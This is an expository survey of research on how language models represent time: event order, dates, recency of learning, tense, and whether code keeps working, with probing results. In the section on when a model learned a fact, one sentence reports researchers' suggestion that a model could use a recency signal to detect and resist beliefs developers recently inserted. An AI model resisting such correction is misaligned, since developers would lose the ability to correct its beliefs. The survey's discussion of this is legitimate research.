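Since the early chatbots, models have also done better on tests of event order when a text tells events in the order they happened. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, called this narrative bias. They measured it in MATRES, a collection of mostly news texts with labelled event pairs, by separating the pairs that go against the order of telling from the rest. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 85.8 out of 100 on pairs that fit the order of telling and 2.57 on those that went against it.

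GPT-3.5 seems to replace the order of events with the order of the text, but it could also be answering "before" almost every time. In the training data, the event that came first in the text also happened first in about 50% of cases, and GPT-3.5 scored 53.3 over all pairs. The two explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart in this test. GPT-3.5's successor, the first ChatGPT model, scored 37.6 on the pairs that went against the order of the text and 39.8 overall, so it had no clear bias toward that order but was worse at the task.

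Fang and colleagues also described a tense bias. For a pair of verb forms, they counted how often each order occurs:

b(past, present, before) = n(before) / [n(before) + n(after)],

where n is the number of pairs with those forms and that order. In MATRES, a verb in the past tense followed by one in its base form, as in "told" and "to offer", describes events in that order 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 on pairs that fit such patterns and 36.7 on pairs that broke them. A model can thus get many orders right by recognising verb forms, much as the probes in earlier sections could get tenses right by recognising "will".

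The 360 stories separate the possible shortcuts better because the event list sometimes orders events differently from the story. DeepSeek's accuracy on answered before/after pairs was 91% when the story and the list both put the earlier event first, about 92% when only one of them did, and 74% when neither did. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, with 71% in the last case. A general preference for the word "before" can't fully explain the drop, because DeepSeek did well when only the list put the later event first, and "after" was the right answer there too. Gemini failed whenever the list put the later event first, with accuracies of 38% or lower, so it seems to have followed the list more than the story.

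In a regression controlling for the distance between sentences, the two reversals together had a significant effect for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but not for GPT-6-Luna. Most pairs that a story told in reverse were also reversed in the list, so the models did worst on ordinary flashbacks.

### The same effect with pictures

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, found a related effect in 38 models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a sequence of pictures and asked whether a statement about the order of two events was true, such as that Fred drove his car before he put the groceries on the fence. Models did better with "before" and "then" than with "after" and "earlier". Song and colleagues attribute this to iconicity, an effect known from research on human readers, in which a description is easier to understand when its clauses follow the order of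 events.

The figures below are average accuracies, in percent, for the five best models.

| Time word | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| before | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| after | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| then | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| earlier | 74.8 | 38.5 |

True statements with "before" or "then" name the events in the order of the pictures, and true statements with "after" or "earlier" name them in reverse. Matching order did not seem to make true statements easier to understand, since the models did equally well with "before" and "after", and better with "earlier" than with "then". False statements with "after" or "earlier" name the events in picture order, and the models wrongly accepted these more often, so a matching order seems to make a statement look true.

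The effect is also small. If every wrong answer to a false statement counts as an acceptance, the models accepted statements in picture order about 4 percentage points more often than statements in reverse order, and true statements about 20 points more often than false ones. A statement's truth therefore affected the models' answers far more than its clause order did, though they still scored well below the 82.5% that people achieved.

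### Results from stronger models

Most of these models were small or cheap. Sakhawat and colleagues spent $8.84 on their entire experiment. *Time Tells* (Sun, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested larger ones, including GPT-4 and two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-Reasoner and QwQ-32B. The models had to put event sentences from biographies into the right order. When the sentences gave explicit dates, each reasoning model ordered the whole set correctly 63% of the time, GPT-4 60%, and each of three human annotators 56%.

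In a second set of passages, phrases such as "eight years later" replaced some dates. DeepSeek-Reasoner still scored 60% and QwQ-32B 59%, while people's scores dropped more sharply. But hiding a single year often ruined the order a model produced. The first set had only 30 passages and the second 70, so a difference of a few points means little. Reasoning at length also helped greatly when *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort historical events from memory.

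Given these results, the small models' weaknesses are unlikely to be a fixed limit. The results are weaker evidence about flashbacks, because a model can order the events in a dated biography by sorting the dates instead of following the plot.

### Does the order of telling stand in for the order of events?

A model that always put events in the order they were told would get every flashback wrong. GPT-3.5 came close to that, but DeepSeek was right on 74% of the pairs in which both the story and the list put the later event first. For the better models, the order of telling is therefore at most a default that other evidence can override.

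Assuming that events happened in the order they are told is a reasonable default. In the 360 stories, 76% of the before/after pairs appear in the order in which they happened, and human readers make the same assumption when nothing in a text indicates otherwise. But Qiu and colleagues found only a weak link between sentence order and event order in the kind of raw text that models learn from.

Models do have a separate internal signal for the order in which a story is told. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which had appeared first. The 8B and 70B models both reached at least 70% accuracy when the passages were far apart in the book. The researchers then shuffled the book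 in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot, and accuracy stayed about the same. The models must therefore have used position in the text rather than an understanding of the story.

The experimenters located this signal by giving the models a long list of random nouns and recording the output of each attention head. In one head of each model, the outputs for successive stretches of text lined up along a single direction w. When a passage from the book appears again at the end of the prompt, this head looks up the first occurrence and retrieves its position. To test whether the models use the signal, the experimenters removed the part of the head's output along w at the repeated passages, and accuracy fell by 10% to 15%, to near chance. Multiplying the same part by 1.75 improved the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

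Pink and colleagues asked only about the order of telling, so their experiment doesn't show whether models also use this signal to work out what happened first. Removing the signal while a model answers questions about flashbacks would help test this. A model that relies on the signal should then get more flashbacks right and more ordinary pairs wrong. However, the signal might be too coarse for the 360 stories, which have a median length of 241 words, because the models were near chance on passages close together in the novel.

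A probe trained on ordinary stories to distinguish "now" from "later" could score well using only position in the text, because most texts describe later states later. The test set needs flashbacks, in which the later state is described first, to rule this out.

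## Before and after in the world: dates and recency in a model's activations

The order of sentences in a story helps a model infer which event happened first. When the question is whether Cleopatra died before Dante, there is no story to use, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned roughly when each person died, that information should appear in its activations as it processes their names.

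### A time line in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such dates in Meta's Llama-2 models. They used the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, title or headline and trained a linear probe to predict the date. Each vector has at least 4,096 numbers, enough for an ordinary regression to fit noise, so they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

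‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

A contains the vectors, Y contains the true dates, and the second term penalises large weights. The table shows R², the share of the variation in dates that the probe predicts for entries it was not trained on.

| Model | Year of death | Year of release | Date of headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

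Nonlinear probes did little better. But a linear probe could reach these scores even if the model had no time line, only a separate feature for each century, because the probe could learn which date goes with which feature. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century of deaths at a time when training the probe and tested it on that century. Their error measure is the share of entries whose predicted dates are closer to a person's true date than that person's own prediction, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Separate century features would not produce such a small rise, although features for overlapping periods might.

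The model also uses some of this information. When experimenters fixed a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model predicted different decades for a prompt saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19". Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed a model's answers by pushing its activations along directions. As they pushed along a "birth year" direction, the model gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1929, then 1957, then 1968. He was born in 1902.

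### How much word associations explain

Texts about people from the same period mention similar wars, titles and places, so the words associated with a name could reveal when the person lived. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which reflect the words each word tends to appear near and stay the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for people's Wikipedia articles reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. The article vectors have an advantage because they already identify which person a name refers to.

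Most of Llama-2's lead over the averaged word vectors came from placing people in the right century. Within a century, the correlation between its predicted and true years was only 0.12. This weakness barely affects R² because 99.6% of the variation in these death years lies between centuries, so a probe that identified only each person's century would score 0.996.

Barenholtz also held out larger blocks of time, each containing a fifth of the people, and Llama-2's R² fell to 0.19. Predicting dates in a single held-out century is easier because the probe is still trained on the centuries on either side. Barenholtz did not retest the artworks or the headlines. The artworks span only 70 years, so their R² of 0.885 requires finer distinctions than centuries, although the artist's name in the prompt helps. Static vectors also can't explain the experiments that changed the model's answers.

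Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations produce a time line at all. Texts that mention 1950 mention 1951 more often than 1850. Suppose that the association between two years depends only on the gap between them and shrinks roughly as

C(gap) = exp(−gap/σ),

where σ sets how quickly it fades. Karkada and colleagues prove that the word vectors for successive years then form a smooth curve whose coordinates are waves. Slow waves separate early years from late ones, and faster waves separate neighbouring years. A linear probe can combine the waves to recover the year, and the more waves it uses, the more precise it becomes. The predicted curves closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

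The formula depends on the size of the gap but not its sign, so these associations place 1950 between 1940 and 1960 without determining whether 1940 or 1960 came first. A probe gets the direction of time from its labels, while a model would have to learn it from other evidence, such as sentences containing "before" or "later".

### Three meanings of a time direction

A direction that runs from "early" to "late" could encode when an event happened, when the model learned of it, or whether it lies before or after the present. These can disagree, as in two invented cases:

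| Fact and its place in training | When it happens | When the model learned it | Relative to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra's death, in a biography used at the end of training | 30 BC | Late | Past |
| The Los Angeles Olympics, in a news story used at the start | 2028 | Early | Future |

The date a text was written can also differ from the date it is about. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recovered dates from the vectors of two commercial embedding models, but its texts were written at the time they were about.

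The period in which a text was written also affects a model's activations. An, Liu and colleagues (*Time Travel Engine*, 2026) had open models answer the same prompts as if they lived in different eras, and computed a vector for each era from the differences in activations. They combined these with vectors from real historical texts. Adding the vector for 1500 to 1700 made Qwen2.5-14B write "thou" and "hath". The eras lay along a curve, though with only four eras its shape is uncertain. The vectors represent how people of a period wrote and thought, rather than the date of an event mentioned in a modern text.

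### When the model learned a fact

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) isolated the time of learning by controlling the order of training. In a set of facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did, they replaced each name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not recognise anyone. They divided the people into six similar groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each. They then asked the model a new kind of question, such as what "sjdhf" means, and averaged the activations for each group.

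To look for an order, they projected the six averages onto the difference between the first group's average and the last group's. This separates the first and last groups but does not force the other four into order. In four independent runs, all six appeared in the order of training. Even projecting onto the difference between the last two groups put the earlier ones in the right order. The averages lie on a straight line only in the plane chosen for the plot, and they curve slightly in another plane.

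Individual activations overlap much more than the averages, but a linear probe could still tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). It did so for people who were absent from the probe's own training, so it had not memorised who belonged to which group. With more natural invented names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Adjacent groups were harder to separate, especially the earliest ones.

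Accuracy fell to 50% when the experimenters mixed the groups from the start of fine-tuning. The groups were otherwise similar, and someone born in the first century BC could be among the last people the model learned about, so the direction can't reflect when the people lived.

Further experiments tested whether the direction records recency:

- Training on one of the groups again moved it to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not record when the model first met a fact.
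- Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards that end.
- After 30 passes over all the groups mixed together, the probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had now seen both equally recently.

The direction therefore seems to combine recency with the amount of training. Part of it may be familiarity, because the difference between names the model had seen and names it had never seen also put the groups in order. But most of the signal remained when the groups were matched on measures of the model's confidence and on activation size, so confidence alone does not explain it.

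A model can use this signal if trained to. After further fine-tuning, a model trained on two groups in sequence could report which group an invented name came from, with 79.8% accuracy on names left out of that fine-tuning. This doesn't show that models ordinarily use the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could use it to recognise beliefs that developers had recently inserted, and resist them. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on facts added after the original training.

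### Whether an event is past or future

Few studies have examined whether models separate past from future events in the world. The closest evidence is the direction in OLMo2-7B that controls the choice between "was" and "will" after a year. That direction concerns years rather than events, and it may have more to do with numbers in general. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year's coordinate in early layers with one from a four-digit number that was not a date, the verb changed as expected more than 90% of the time. They also tried to infer the current year from the models' knowledge of events and other facts, but neither of their two methods gave a clear answer.

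The tense a model uses after a year is also hard to change without editing the model's weights. Weight edits moved the boundary between past and future verbs to within six years of the target in all eight edited models, but the models still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the current year. Prompting worked better in some newer models than in the small OLMo2 model. When a prompt specified the year, Qwen3.5-27B always stated it correctly, and its verb tenses matched that year for 53% of the target years.

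### From two dates to "before"

To answer whether one person was born before another, a model needs to compare two dates, and the words "before" and "after" determine which comparison to make. Little interpretability work has studied these words themselves. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues traced show that a model's answer can depend on such words, but they don't show how the model represents the relation the words express.

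In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They found a direction for birth year in Llama-3-8B and pushed the second person's vector along it. The model changed its answer much more often than after a push in a random direction, so birth years do affect its judgements of "before". The effect occurred only in the first half of the layers. However, the measure counted any changed answer, without checking whether the new answer was correct for the shifted birth year.

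Llama-3-8B did not compare birth years reliably, even though the experiment included only people whose birth years it had stated correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 76%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Walat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between stored knowledge and its use. Models store a surprising amount of factual knowledge, but their performance on questions about time and history is limited because they often misinterpret the period a question refers to or ignore it altogether.

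A model can also score low on ordering events because it doesn't know their dates. Suppose a model can date 60% of events. It would know both dates for about 0.6² = 36% of pairs. If it ordered those correctly and guessed on the other 64%, it would score 36 + 32 = 68%, even if it had no trouble comparing dates.

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* removed the problem of unknown dates. Its experimenters first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept 100 events that it dated correctly, one from each year of the twentieth century. The model then sorted random lists of them, with 20 trials for each length. Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs in the right order with the number in the wrong order:

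τ = (correct pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

The share of correct pairs is therefore (1 + τ)/2, which gives the last column.

| Events in the list | Lists sorted perfectly | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 94% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 83% |

A list of ten events has 45 pairs, so getting 94% of them right leaves two or three errors, and a single error makes the whole list wrong. GPT-4.1 usually put two events in the right order but rarely ordered a long list without a mistake. Spacing the events further apart raised the share of perfect ten-event lists only slightly, to 20%.

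The experimenters tested reasoning models on US presidents instead of world events. GPT-4.1 perfectly sorted 36% of ten-name lists and no list of 30 or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list perfectly, up to 43 names, as did GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort. At minimal effort, GPT-5 did about as badly as GPT-4.1 on long lists.

Both reasoning models came out in 2025, so reasoning closed the gap for this task well before the current models. Presidents are easier to order than world events because their order is a famous list that a model may have memorised. In one published trace, Claude first wrote out the presidents' terms of office, then checked which names were on the list it had to sort. Once the dates are in the text, the model can compare them there instead of doing the whole comparison in its activations before it answers.

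## “The code works” and “the code will keep working”: what each sentence says

"The code works" and "the code will keep working" differ on how long a present state will last, which can't be settled by knowing when an event happened. They also differ in tense, but the contrast between present and future is weaker than it looks because "works" already describes more than the present moment.

### A present tense that covers more than the present

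"Mary ate oatmeal for breakfast this morning" reports a particular event, and linguists call such sentences episodic. "Mary eats oatmeal for breakfast" is habitual. Its truth depends on a regularity, so no single breakfast makes it true or false. Carlson (2006), in the *Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics*, also counts as habitual sentences about dispositions, such as "glass breaks easily", and functions, such as "soap is used to remove dirt".

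"The code works" belongs in this group. It can be true when nobody is running the code. "The code is working" describes a run in progress or a condition that may be temporary. Confusing the two forms can cause practical problems. Friedrich and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that tells a passenger "You miss flights" when it should say "You are missing the flight", so the passenger takes it for small talk and keeps shopping.

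Habitual sentences tolerate exceptions. "Elena eats oatmeal for breakfast" can be true even if she sometimes skips it, and "the code works" can be true despite an occasional time-out. Habitual sentences also imply that the pattern isn't a coincidence. Carlson describes a tiny town where every resident happens to chew only sugarless gum, unknown to the others. To accept "Residents of this town chew sugarless gum" is to accept that something causes the pattern, such as the local dentist's advice, and that a newcomer would probably do the same. Similarly, a program that once returned the right answer by luck worked on that occasion, but few programmers would say that it works.

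This implied cause makes "the code works" suggest that the code will keep working, since whatever made it succeed today will probably still be there tomorrow. Philosophers describe dispositions in similar terms. According to van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, sentences such as "This cube is water soluble" ascribe stable and enduring properties, while "This piece burns now" does not. *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* explains dispositions through habituals: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it has some intrinsic property in virtue of which it does M in C. For a sorting program, that property is the way it is written.

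Code doesn't fit this account perfectly, because it can stop working without any change to its text, for instance when an online service it calls shuts down. Whether it keeps working therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on who edits it.

"The code works" also suggests, but does not entail, that the code will keep working. Someone can say "The code works, but it will break when the certificate expires tomorrow" without contradicting themselves.

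### What "keep" adds

A speaker can assert that the code will work later with "The code will keep working", deny it with "The code won't keep working", or ask about it with "Will the code keep working?" A listener would normally conclude from all three that the code works now. Linguists call content projective if it is still conveyed when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, and they often call such content a presupposition.

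Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, trace this behaviour to an event's preconditions, which must hold for it to happen. Joe Biden must be in Delaware before he can leave it, and code must work before it can stop working. Roberts and Simons argue that speakers who mention such an event, even to deny it or ask about it, usually take its precondition for granted.

The standard view is that "stop" and "continue" presuppose an earlier occurrence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on presupposition lists both verbs as triggers. "Keep" is less clear. Nagy, in *The Semantics of Aspectualizers in English*, follows the linguist Alice Freed, who argued in 1979 that "continue" presupposes an earlier occurrence, while "keep" has one only as a consequence, and sometimes not at all. For example, "Someone kept slamming the door all night" doesn't imply that anyone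 had slammed it before. Palmer, in *Lexical aspect in English* (2009), contrasts "After the treatment, Sue continued to feel ill", where Sue was ill before the treatment, with "After the treatment, Sue kept feeling ill", where the illness began afterwards.

Both of these examples with "keep" describe something that happens repeatedly, and the first occurrence can fall inside the period in question. For code, working is closer to a state, and Nagy notes that "keep" with a state means the state continues. So "will keep working" at least strongly suggests that the code works now. Context can override this suggestion, as in "Once we fix the bug, the code will keep working for years," which describes code that is broken today. "Will continue to work" is a safer choice for an experiment that needs a clear presupposition.

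The table applies these distinctions to six sentences in an ordinary context.

| Sentence | That the code works now | That it will work later |
|---|---|---|
| The code worked | Leaves open, often suggests the opposite | Leaves open |
| The code passed its tests at noon | Suggests | Weakly suggests |
| The code is working | Entails | Leaves open |
| The code works | Entails | Suggests |
| The code will work | Leaves open | Entails |
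| The code will keep working | Presupposes or strongly suggests | Entails |

"Worked" is about the past and "will work" is about the future, and neither settles whether the code works now. "Works" and "will keep working" both convey that it does. They differ mainly in that a speaker who says "works" only suggests that the code will continue to work, while one who says "will keep working" commits to it.

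A tense direction like the ones Klerings and colleagues found would therefore be the wrong measure of persistence. It would group "will keep working" with "will work", which doesn't imply that the code works now, and separate both from "works". An experiment on persistence has to hold tense constant, for instance by comparing "The code works reliably" with "The code works for now".

### States that last until something ends them

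Someone who hears that the code works will assume it still works an hour later. Early AI researchers, who wanted programs to reason in formal logic, found this assumption surprisingly hard to express. The difficulty became known as the frame problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Suppose a program has one rule for the colour that painting produces and another for the position that moving produces. These rules don't imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither says that moving leaves an object's colour unchanged. Programmers can add a rule for each property that each action doesn't change, but 100 actions and 50 properties would require almost 5,000 such rules.

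A shorter solution is the "common sense law of inertia", the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this default because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. For example, learning that a server has crashed should remove the conclusion that the website is still up. Logicians developed systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

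The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave persistence a formal definition in 1982. In McDermott's *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, a fact p persists from a state s with lifetime r if

p is true at s, and at every later state s′ within r, either p is true or p has ceased between s and s′.

A second, more important rule lets a reasoner assume that p has not ceased unless other information implies that it has. In McDermott's words, ceasing is so rare that "it never happens unless we hear about it".

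Suppose the code works on 1 June and the fact has a lifetime of 30 days. Without other news, a reasoner can conclude that the code works on 20 June. If the reasoner learns that someone will delete a required file on 10 June, it can still conclude that the code works on 9 June, but no longer that it works on 20 June. The reasoner can't conclude whether the code works on 15 July, because the lifetime limits how long the information can be relied on and doesn't predict when the code will fail.

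A fact's lifetime depends on the kind of fact. McDermott gives a lifetime of scores of years to a boulder's location, minutes to a sleeping cat's and seconds to an awake cat's. A rule that any boulder seen in a place will stay there for 50 years would keep the boulder there forever, because the rule would apply again at the end of each 50 years. The same kind of rule for cats would keep every cat where it is permanently.

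McDermott's solution is that observation supplies a persistence from the start. Someone who sees a boulder learns directly that it will be there for a good while, rather than extrapolating from its presence at this instant. This fits the habitual reading of "the code works", where a listener would learn in one step that the code works and that this can be relied on for some time.

McDermott also distinguishes observers from planners. An astronomer watching an uninhabited planet can treat "boulders stay put" as a rule that is nearly always right. Someone planning to build a house on a boulder relies on the same rule but could also have the boulder moved, so the boulder's future depends partly on the plan. A programmer is in the planner's position with respect to code.

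Because of inertia, "Does it work now?" and "Will it work next week?" usually have the same answer. A language model could therefore answer both from a single representation of the present state and be right most of the time. The answers differ only when something ends the state, so a test needs many such cases.

Language models sometimes misapply inertia. In *ProRAC* (2025), language models worked through a series of actions and updated their description of the world after each one. They sometimes changed the state of an object that the action had not affected, or failed to update one that it had. They also overlooked indirect effects, such as a spoon moving when a robot moves the cup it is in.

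### Testing whether models know how long states last

*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, the oldest widely used test, which has 1,893 common-sense questions about time. One of its five categories, stationarity, has 279 questions about whether a state holds for a very long time or indefinitely. In one item, a woman renews an old acquaintance in a place called Ranchipur, and the question is "Is she still in Ranchipur?"

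Each question comes with several candidate answers, and a model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. Stationarity looks comparatively easy by this measure. In *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (2020), BERT scored 57.6% on stationarity, compared with 33.4% on event duration and 36.5% on event order. Qiu and colleagues also found it one of the easier categories for 2023 models.

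But stationarity questions have only 3.1 candidate answers on average, while duration questions have 9.4, which leaves more chances for a mistake. If errors on different answers were independent, a score of 57.6% with 3.1 answers would mean judging each answer correctly about 84% of the time, since 0.84^3.1 ≈ 0.58. The same calculation gives 89% for duration. This estimate is rough because a model's errors on one question are probably related, but it suggests that stationarity was no easier for BERT than duration.

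Later datasets cover how long a statement stays true. *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (2023) describes TNLI, in which a model reads a statement about an action and a follow-up sentence, then decides whether the follow-up supports the statement's continued validity, invalidates it or has no bearing on it. For example, "The site is back online" would invalidate "The engineer is restarting the server". *Chronocept* (2025) represents validity as a probability curve over time instead of a category, whereas McDermott's lifetime is a single cut-off. The curve has separate parameters for location, width and skew, so it can represent a statement that becomes valid quickly and expires slowly.

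The probabilities that models assign to facts about the past reflect fairly well when those facts were true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether 18 models gave a higher probability to a fact with a correct date than to the same fact with a wrong one. The five best did so 72% to 83% of the time. Averaged over all the models, the probability was highest for dates within the period when the fact was true and fell gradually outside it. The study presents this as evidence of at least a basic representation of time. But a simple association between a president's name and the years in office could produce a similar curve.

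Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, asked twelve models the more general question of whether the answer to a factual question stays the same or changes over time. They collected 4,757 questions, most from users of a chat assistant, and translated them to cover seven languages. The scores below are weighted F1 averages over the languages, and random guessing gets 0.637.

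| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Phi-3 medium (4k) | 0.503 |
| Small classifier trained for the task | 0.906 |

The best general models come close to the trained classifier, while the 8B Llama model that many of the tense experiments used scores barely above chance. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen's 32B model beat its 72B model.

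Pletenev and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty reveals the same distinction. For each answer they measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own words, and the average entropy of its predictions. The correlations with whether the answer changes over time were between 0.17 and 0.35, so even the strongest explains only about 12% of the variation (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Uncertainty is also an indirect measure, since a model may be unsure because it has learned that the answer changes or because it never learned the answer. A probe on the activations would be a more direct test, but the study did not include one.

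Knowing that a kind of fact can change is easier than detecting that a particular fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when an event ends an earlier state without the text saying so. In its main example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, but never says that the cycling has stopped. In McDermott's terms, the model is told about the injury and has to infer that the cycling has ceased.

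The test has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each comes with three requests:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request that takes the old state for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day
- a neutral request that depends on the new state, such as a commuting plan for this week

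The best model got 55.2% right overall. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so weak models alone can't explain the result, though newer ones may do better. Models often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's request. Similarly, "Will the code keep working after the upgrade?" presupposes that the code works now, and a model may accept this even if an earlier message implied that the code is already broken.

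Some of the required inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on holiday in Arizona could write the same message. A model could reasonably assume, by inertia, that the user still lives in Portland. The long histories also test memory, so the 55.2% reflects both memory and how well models understand persistence.

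### No direct comparison of activations

No published study appears to compare a model's activations on "the code works" and "the code will keep working", or on a similar pair such as "the bridge holds" and "the bridge will keep holding". The nearest work concerns habitual and episodic sentences. *Decomposing Generalization* (2019) broke this distinction into graded properties, such as how far a verb refers to a particular event, and trained models to predict them. Word vectors that take the sentence into account contained most of the information needed for these predictions.

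Friedrich and colleagues report that a later system built on BERT and GPT-2 sorted clauses into types, including events, states and generalisations, with an F1 score of 79.1, compared with an estimated 78.6 for people. When the training data came only from other genres, the score fell to 70.7. They add that most verbs strongly favour one type, which models can memorise. "Work" easily takes both readings, so it would make a useful test verb. But even a perfect detector of habitual sentences would only identify "the code works" as habitual, without showing how long the model expects the code to work.

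A direct test could use the same sentence in different contexts:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Expected to last past Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| The service that the code calls shuts down on Friday | The code works | No |
| The café that the programmer likes shuts down on Friday | The code works | Yes |

The experimenter would record the vector at "works" in many such pairs and train a probe to predict whether the code should still work the following week. The second sentence never changes, so the probe could not rely on its tense or wording. Testing on new kinds of threat, such as expiring licences and full disks, would show whether the probe had learned more than a list of dangerous words. If the probe also separated "The code will keep working" from "The code will work one last time", which are both in the future tense, the model would have a signal for persistence distinct from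 tense.

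## Whether code passes its tests now and later: probes on code models

Running a program's tests shows whether it works, so nobody has to judge it by reading the code. Experimenters can rerun the tests after every change, which gives them exact labels for the program's present and later states. Several teams have used such labels to look for signs of correctness in a model's activations.

### A direction for correct code

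The probabilities a language model assigns to code do not reliably show whether the code is correct. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) give the example of a task to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama-7B gives a higher probability to a program that returns the wrong sum, because it steps through the odd positions, than to a correct program. The correct program did not rank first either when the model was asked how confident it was in each one.

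They therefore looked for a direction in the activations. For each task, they had the model read one program that passes the tests and one that fails, and recorded the vector at the last token of each. They subtracted one vector from the other and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction v along which these differences vary most across tasks. A program with vector h gets the score h·v, and they chose the sign of v so that correct programs mostly score higher. They repeated this for every layer and kept the layer that worked best on a separate set of tasks.

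The main test used the direction to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The tasks came from the public collections HumanEval, which has short algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, whose problems require outside libraries. The table compares the direction with the best of three confidence measures: the program's probability, a verbal rating and a true-or-false judgement. All figures are percentages.

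| Model | BigCodeBench, direction | BigCodeBench, confidence | HumanEval, direction | HumanEval, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.1 | 28.9 | 49.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.4 | 41.1 | 60.7 | 36.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 50.3 | 24.7 | 41.4 | 28.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 56.3 | 27.3 | 44.0 | 36.5 |

The direction won in every case, although the experimenters fitted it on only 46 BigCodeBench tasks or 15 HumanEval tasks at a time.

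The probability measure did far worse than guessing on BigCodeBench, with an accuracy of 5% to 6%. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to one of the failing programs than to the correct one, probably because language models had written all the failing programs, while the correct one was the benchmark's reference solution. The pairs used to fit the direction differed in the same way, so a direction that captured the style of reference solutions would score well in this test without representing correctness.

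A second experiment partly addresses this worry. Ribeiro and Devanbu had each model write several solutions to a task and used the direction to choose among them, so all the candidates came from the same model. On BigCodeBench, the best version of this method improved on the model's ordinary success rate by 51.1% on average, compared with 32.5% for choosing at random. The direction therefore carries some information about correctness itself, but choosing with it was only about 14% more successful than choosing at random (1.511/1.325 ≈ 1.14).

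### 576 configurations and no best one

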